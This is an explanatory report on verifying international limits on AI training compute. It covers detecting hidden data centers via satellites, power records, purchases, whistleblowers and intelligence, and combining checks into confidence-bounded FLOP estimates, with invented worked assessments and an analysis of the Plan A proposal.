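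Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power in use at 170 MW.

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

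In 90 days, that much computing could do between 1.1 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is good enough for a rule with a threshold of 10^26, because even the low end is above it. If the threshold were 2 × 10^26, which falls within the range, inspectors would have to go inside to determine whether the computing capacity exceeded it.

The estimate of a site's computing power depends heavily on the chip model. If the same 170 MW ran B200s, the site would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Epoch AI could narrow down the model because Huawei owns the site and makes its own chips. A verifier might have no such clue about a building whose owner is unknown.

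### How large a site must be to stand out

An H100 needs between 1 and 1.4 kilowatts, depending on how much of the server, network and cooling one counts. Koopmanschap and Barten give a floor area of roughly 2,000 square meters for 10,000 H100s. The table scales that area in proportion.

| H100s | Power | Floor space | FLOP in 90 days | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1–1.4 MW | 200 m² | 3 × 10^24 | Like the cooling plant of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
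| 10,000 | 10–14 MW | 2,000 m² | 3 × 10^25 | Unusually large cooling equipment for a small building |
| 100,000 | 100–140 MW | 20,000 m² | 3 × 10^26 | A major industrial site with heavy cooling and its own substation |

A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to overlook, but the verifier still has to distinguish it from ordinary data centers and heavy industry. At 10,000, the main clue is a cooling system that is unusually large for the building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But the country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so that 3% is still more than 170,000 buildings. The verifier has to look for a tall group of towers on the ground, since some ordinary buildings have small units on the roof.

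A site with 1,000 H100s hardly stands out. It can use air-cooled chillers, which many ordinary buildings also have. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW by their figures, is based on a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. With only four small sites, a program that could recognize half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. But they do not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively concealing them.

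False alarms matter just as much in a real search. Suppose a program detects every AI data center above 10 MW but also wrongly flags one ordinary building in 1,000. In a country with a million buildings to check, it would flag about 1,000 ordinary ones, and investigators would need other evidence to tell them apart from the data centers.

The 10 MW limit also allows more computing every year. Ten megawatts can power about 7,000 H100s, or B200s with the computing power of more than 10,000 H100s. Estimates of the yearly improvement in computing per watt range from 1.34× to 1.6×. At those rates, a 10 MW site will be able to do between 2.4 and 4 times as much computing three years from now.

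### Electricity records

AI chips often run day and night, so their electricity use is high and steady, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility company's records could therefore point to data centers that satellite images miss, including those inside ordinary buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten mention refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines as other customers with the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW, enough for roughly 54,000 H100s, so an unexplained load of that size could be a cryptocurrency mine or an AI data center. The world also has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, though the estimate probably leaves some out, and Scher and Thiergart note that more than 80% of data center electricity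 goes to work other than AI.

The records are much less useful for smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data center. A site drawing 100 kW, enough for 100 H100s, would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, or a spy, to get its records. A site that generates its own power may not appear in those records, although gas turbines are visible from above, as they were in Memphis.

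Using electricity records to find undeclared data centers has a precedent in economics, where researchers compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether officials were exaggerating. Those comparisons covered a whole economy, and Wasil and colleagues think rough measurements may detect only large violations. No published test shows how often electricity records lead investigators to an AI data center.

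### Purchases and payments

Building a data center involves many purchases besides chips, such as transformers, chillers, generators and network equipment. Epoch AI's cost model puts the cost of 1 GW of IT power at $38 billion, so a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million. Servers and network equipment account for $260 million of this, and the building, land and utility connections for the other $120 million. A 1 MW site would cost about $38 million, which is an ordinary investment for a large company.

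Customs records can show when a region imports more equipment than its declared sites need. Epoch AI maintains a database that combines customs data with figures on domestic production to estimate where AI chips are. Trade records also revealed the imports by Megaspeed that nobody could fully account for. These records usually identify an importer and a port, so a verifier can use them to decide which company to question but not which building to visit.

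Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. In one case from the early 2010s, a bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million. Bank reports can therefore expose hidden payments, but a single case chosen for its success doesn't show how often they do. The best available guesses may be the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud that Epoch AI used in its smuggling estimate. A state can also avoid commercial banks by financing a project through its own agencies.

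The forum post *aml for ai as a verification mechanism* (AML stands for anti-money laundering) proposes combining all these records. It describes how acquaintances of the author in Ukraine connected an AI tool to the government's procurement website to estimate how much computing power the country has. Combining records could help a lot in finding small sites. A 1 MW chiller order means little on its own, but it looks suspicious if the buyer also ordered network switches for a warehouse that supposedly stores furniture.

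### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who work at a hidden site can reveal things that no outside measurement can, including who uses the chips and what for. Scher and colleagues point out that a data center depends on many people besides AI researchers, such as operators, hardware sellers and cooling technicians. They also expect plenty of whistleblowers under a treaty like theirs, since governments would probably sign one only if many people were already worried about AI.

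The chance that someone reports a secret site rises with the number of people who know about it, following the same formula as random checks of chips. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the site within a year, a site that 200 people know about has an 87% chance of being exposed that year. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%. Nobody has measured each person's actual chance of reporting a secret AI project, and it would probably be much lower where reporting means prison. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues who share the same loyalties or fears don't. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear.

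Rewards can encourage people to report undeclared data centers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch together received $83 million after the company settled for $415 million. But in that case the government wanted the information. A government that is hiding a data center may stop employees from contacting inspectors.

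Regular interviews are a partial answer. If inspectors routinely speak to many employees in private, nobody has to risk asking for a meeting. Inspectors can also compare the answers with each other and with site documents. For instance, a technician may remember installing cooling for a room that isn't on the floor plan. Baker and colleagues again rate the effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how well people lie. In experiments, people do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from the truth, so inconsistent details are better evidence than an interviewer's impression.

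Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the other country's consent. Their record on secret nuclear sites is mixed. The United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, before it began operating. In Iraq, agencies missed most of the nuclear program before 1991 and then overestimated what was left. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials relied on an informant who later admitted making up his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Baker and colleagues add that other countries may struggle to check an agency's claims, because the agency will not want to reveal its sources.

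Insiders already talk about AI data centers. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan for a site still under construction. This is mildly encouraging, because the information came out before the chips were running. But the project broke no treaty, so those people took a much smaller risk than someone exposing a violation would.

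### Whether to look for buildings or chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips partly because fewer than 20 factories make the relevant ones, while hundreds or thousands of data centers are large enough to attract a verifier's attention. They also think a government could probably hide a group of 5,000 chips if it managed to get them.

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about combining methods. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, and think each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. They treat satellite images as only a supplement, so they don't really disagree with Scher and Thiergart about buildings. Scher and Thiergart also think whistleblowers and interviews are likely to be effective, and they recommend monitoring data center construction as well as chips. The two groups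 differ mainly in how much confidence they place in a search that does not begin with the chips.

That confidence depends partly on whether the methods fail independently. Suppose satellite images, electricity records and insiders each have a 60% chance of exposing a large site. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.4^3 ≈ 94%

But a small site has less cooling, uses less electricity and employs fewer people, so all three methods are less likely to expose it. If each has a 10% chance, the combined chance is only 27%. Adding methods therefore helps much more against large sites than against small ones.

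Chip tracking does little about chips that disappeared before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if tracking stops new chips from reaching hidden sites, the verifier has to search only for the chips that were already missing when the agreement started. The verifier could then spend years following up old sales records and tips, while the missing chips wear out and nobody can legally replace them. If tracking fails, new hidden sites can appear as fast as investigators find the old ones.

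## Calculating how much computing the checks leave possible

The checks give the verifier results in different forms, such as a sample of registered chips, a gap in a data center's chip-hours and a map of suspicious buildings. Someone deciding whether to trust an agreement needs these results combined into one statement, such as "with at least 95% confidence, undeclared chips in this country did less than 10^26 FLOP between January and March".

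### Adding up the limits

One way to get there has four steps:

1. Divide up the places where a cheat could hide computing, so that every chip belongs to exactly one of them.
2. For each place, find an upper limit on the hidden chips, and the chance that this limit is too low.
3. Convert the chips to FLOP and add up the limits.
4. Add up the chances of error and subtract the total from 100%.

With five places and a 1% chance of error for each, the confidence is at least 95%. This is true even if the errors are related, because adding the chances of error assumes the worst case, in which the errors never overlap. The total is pessimistic, though, because a cheat is unlikely to have hidden the maximum in all five places.

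A confidence of 95% means that, whatever the true amount, this procedure would set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the country has a 95% chance of being honest, because that chance also depends on how likely the country was to cheat in the first place.

The statement also has to give the number format. One H100 does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization, and all the conversions below use that figure. Training with 8-bit numbers could double the figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases its H100-equivalents on the 8-bit format.

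### Counting the same chips twice

Adding an estimate of smuggled chips to the gap between factory records and owners' declarations counts those chips twice, because the factory records already include them. Suppose the gap is 900,000 chips, and a separate study estimates that smugglers moved 660,000, which is Epoch AI's median for China. The number of missing chips is still 900,000, not 1.56 million. The mistake would add about 2 × 10^27 FLOP to the residual, the amount of computing that could still be hidden.

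The smuggling estimate can explain part of the gap, leaving about 240,000 chips unexplained. But the limit stays at 900,000, because knowing that smugglers took a chip doesn't show where it is.

Double counting can also make the residual too small. If a cloud company and its customer both declare the same 100,000 rented chips and the verifier subtracts them twice, another 100,000 chips could go undeclared without appearing in the residual.

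A registry can prevent both mistakes by giving each chip one entry with one status, such as confirmed, destroyed or missing. Estimates from revenue or trade data don't identify individual chips, so the verifier has to work out which chips each estimate covers before adding anything.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose a verifier compares declarations with sales records, inspects chips picked at random from those records, and pings every chip listed in them. Suppose each check has an 80% chance of exposing a particular hidden cluster. If the checks were independent, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.2^3, or 0.8%.

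But all three checks rely on the same sales records. If there is a 10% chance that the cluster's chips are not in those records, all three fail together at least 10% of the time. The general formula is

chance that every check misses = s + (1 − s) × m^n

where s is the chance that the shared record is wrong, m is each check's chance of missing the cluster when the record is right, and n is the number of checks. For each check to have an 80% chance overall, m has to be about 11%, so the result is

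0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11^3 ≈ 10.1%

A fourth check that used the same records would barely change this.

Chip keys cause the same problem. Attestation, pings and a registry's regular confirmations can all depend on the chip's private key, so someone who extracts the key can defeat all three. Cankaya therefore argues that signing keys and seals should not be the only layer of defense. Power meters and staff interviews don't depend on keys or sales records, so adding one of them may help more than adding another check that depends on either.

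Even estimates that researchers make separately can share errors. One of the two ChinaTalk writers whose totals for China matched warned that both totals could be "wrong in ways that happen to equalize".

### Plan A's estimates

In *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), AI Futures Project estimates how much computing would escape its proposed agreement between the United States and China. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction, so the estimates apply only if governments carry it out.

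The best-known figure is that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% untracked. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips are in huge data centers that are hard to hide, and that investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. For new chips, the plan relies on the small number of companies that design and make them. Factories and buyers would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell them.

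The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the policies competently, and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well.

An 80% interval usually leaves a 10% chance that the true value is above the top. The 98.5% figure is therefore close to a cautious estimate with about 90% confidence, and the team's central estimate is more favorable. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, give a similar figure, about 99%, but that is the share of AI computing in large data centers that owners could declare, not how much of it inspectors would confirm.

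These shares are fractions of the chip stock at the start of the deal. In the scenario, that stock would be about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The table applies the shares to that stock and to the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

| Hidden share | H100s, from 22 million | FLOP in 90 days | H100s, from 200 million | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
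| 0.1% (optimistic end) | 22,000 | 7 × 10^25 | 200,000 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 0.75% (1.5 million chips, the team's median) | 165,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 million | 5 × 10^27 |
| 1.5% (the widely reported figure) | 330,000 | 10^27 | 3 million | 9 × 10^27 |

Even the smallest amount in the table is 70 times the MIRI draft's limit on training runs. The largest amount is nearly 20 times the computing used in the largest training runs known in late 2025.

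The 1.5% could mean different numbers of chips, because Astral Codex Ten applies it to the world's chips in one place and to China's own chips in another. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's chips was 330,000 H100-equivalents, while 1.5% of ChinaTalk's figure for China, 2.8 million, was 42,000.

AI Futures Project accepts a residual of this size because it expects a hidden project to progress slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a project with 1.5% of the computing would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the plan would also make all AI research public, so a hidden project could use every published improvement. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. The group's estimate therefore depends on the agreement slowing improvements in algorithms, which the plan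 tries to do by letting AI improve mainly through more computing.

One commenter on AI Futures Project's blog thinks China would probably cheat, and puts the chance much higher than 10%, because signing the deal and running a covert project would slow America down whatever happened to the project. A higher chance of cheating makes a clean inspection less reassuring, but it doesn't change the 0.1% to 1.4% range, which already assumes that China tries. Suppose the checks miss a hidden project 5% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then lower a 10% chance of cheating to about 0.6%, and a 50% chance to about 5%.

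The team acknowledges that its estimates are rough. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The estimates may also change, since the team was still updating supplements in late September, according to Timewell's guide to the scenario.

Past smuggling gives some reason to doubt the optimistic end of 0.1%, although it happened without a registry. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3% of the world's stock of chips was smuggled, 30 times as much. The true amount may be higher, since *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China, or over a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

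### An invented assessment of one attested run

A developer claims that it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 attested H100s over 90 days. The verifier has this evidence:

- All 32,000 chips gave valid attestations.
- The starting weights match the ones that a public random-number generator produces from the committed data.
- The verifier re-ran 300 of the run's 10,000 segments, picked at random, and all of them matched.
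- The developer loaded its data beforehand, and less than 1 GB came in over the monitored link during training.
- Attested chips wrote 2 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens and signed certificates for them. The developer describes the other 13 trillion as human writing.

The 300 matches show, with 95% confidence, that outside chips interfered with fewer than 1% of the segments. This doesn't limit how many FLOP those chips could have contributed, because a developer could import a whole trained model in one segment. The link makes that harder, since 1 GB is much less than even one compressed update for a trillion-parameter model. But someone could have hidden weights in the data loaded beforehand or brought them in on a disk.

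Even a perfect result from the network taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed would not show how much computing outside the cluster went into the training data. The largest uncertainty is therefore the 13 trillion tokens without certificates. If the developer secretly used a model with 100 billion parameters to generate 1 trillion of them, and kept one draft in 100, that would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

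The strongest statement the verifier could sign is:

> All declared chips gave valid attestations. With 95% confidence, outside chips changed the weights in fewer than 1% of training segments. This statement sets no limit on the computing used to produce 13 trillion tokens of uncertified data or to run earlier experiments.

### An invented assessment of one company

A company declares 100,000 H100s, some owned and some rented, and claims that it did no training on unattested chips. Its invoices and cloud providers' bills list 100,000 chips in total. Inspectors check 3,000 of the declared chips at random and find every one, so with 95% confidence fewer than 100 chips (0.1%) are missing.

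The verifier also needs to know what the chips did. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a method meant to show that a company has shifted computing away from making its AI more capable. The company would log every job in a database, with its GPU-hours, chip type and who ran it. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data. The company would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

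Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Nobody has tested this, so the verifier has to treat it as an assumption. Six percent of the company's computing is equivalent to 6,000 chips. With the 100 that could be missing, that makes

6,100 × 3.1 × 10^21 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The largest uncertainty is computing that never appears in the company's records, such as a contractor's cluster. Dean and Larsen list outside computing among the attacks that worry them most, and warn that it can happen without deliberate deception. They recommend that the company state explicitly that it isn't using any. Companies would first make this statement in their safety frameworks under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. The threat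 of a penalty makes a false statement riskier, but the verifier still can't calculate from it how much outside computing the company could have used.

The strongest statement is:

> The company's declared chips did less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training without attestation in these 90 days, with 95% confidence and assuming an error of at most 6% in the company's records. The company states that it used no other chips. The verifier found no evidence of other chips but cannot set an upper limit on how much training they could have done.

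### An invented assessment of one country

A country has registered 2 million H100s and opened its data centers to inspectors. It claims that nobody there trained a model above 10^26 FLOP on unattested chips. The verifier has full factory records and customs data from the country's trading partners.

| Possible hiding place | Evidence | Upper limit in H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Chance the limit is too low |
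|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered chips that have gone missing | 4,600 random checks, all passed | 2,000 | 6 × 10^24 | 1% |
| Undeclared work on chips in declared data centers | Power readings and chip-hours | 20,000 | 6 × 10^25 | 2% |
| Chips that nobody registered | Factory and customs records | 150,000 | 4.7 × 10^26 | 2% |
| Total | | 172,000 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 5% |

A separate study suggests that smugglers brought 60,000 chips into the country. The verifier doesn't add them to the total, because they are already counted among the 150,000 chips that may be unregistered. A satellite search found no undeclared site above 10,000 H100s, but this doesn't lower the total, since 150,000 chips could be split among 15 sites of 10,000 each.

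The unregistered chips are by far the largest uncertainty. Doubling the precision in the declared data centers would cut the total by only 6%, so the verifier should focus on the trade records. The limit of 150,000 is also optimistic by today's standards. ChinaTalk considers its total for China accurate only to within an order of magnitude, and lists computing that China uses remotely in other countries as a major unknown. Without factory records, a verifier might be unable to set a useful limit.

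The strongest statement is:

> With 95% confidence, chips in this country did less than 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP of undeclared work in these 90 days. This limit does not cover chips abroad that the country's companies use remotely.

The country's claim was about a threshold of 10^26, so the verifier can't confirm it, even though no check found a violation.

### What to do about unclear findings

Most alarms may be false even when the checks are good. Suppose a verifier checks 200 data centers every quarter, or 800 checks a year, and each check has a 1% chance of flagging an honest site. The verifier would then get about eight false alarms a year. If two of the 800 checks involve a real violation and the verifier detects 90% of violations, it can expect 1.8 real alarms a year, so about 18% of all alarms would be real.

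A second check on the flagged sites helps a lot if it doesn't share the first one's errors. If it also detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites, about 1.6 real alarms and 0.4 false ones remain, so 80% are real. But if a wrong guess about utilization caused the first alarm, repeating the calculation with the same guess would add nothing.

This is why Baker and colleagues favor responses that become stronger as the evidence does. Suppose a site has 12 million chip-hours that its declared work doesn't explain, as in the earlier audit example. The responses could work like this:

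1. **Clarification.** The company explains the gap, for instance with records of failed jobs or spare machines.
2. **Focused inspection.** Inspectors visit the site, search for undeclared chips and re-run jobs from the hours in question.
3. **Temporary pause.** The company stops using the affected chips until inspectors settle the matter. Under Plan A, chips would eventually have software that lets either the United States or China halt them, as Astral Codex Ten describes. This would work only on chips that the two countries already know about.
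4. **Partial penalty.** If the evidence is still inconclusive, the company faces part of the full penalty, such as a limit on buying new chips.

Each response needs a deadline, because the hidden work may still be going on. Twelve million chip-hours over 90 days is equivalent to about 5,600 H100s running nonstop, which can do another 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a week. A month spent exchanging letters could allow more computing than it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

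A partial penalty will sometimes punish an honest company for a bad sensor, but without one, a cheat could keep every violation just unclear enough to escape punishment. A fair compromise might be to start with a mild, reversible response, such as more frequent inspections, and save severe penalties for gaps that several independent checks confirm.

If the verifier never resolves a gap, it should add that gap to the residual. The 12 million chip-hours would add 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to the country's limit, unless the 20,000 chips allowed for declared data centers already cover them.

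The verifier should also keep a running total of small gaps. If the method has no built-in bias, honest errors should make a site's computing look too high about as often as too low. The chance of the unexplained amount being positive ten quarters in a row by luck is therefore about one in a thousand, even if every gap is too small to trigger an alarm.
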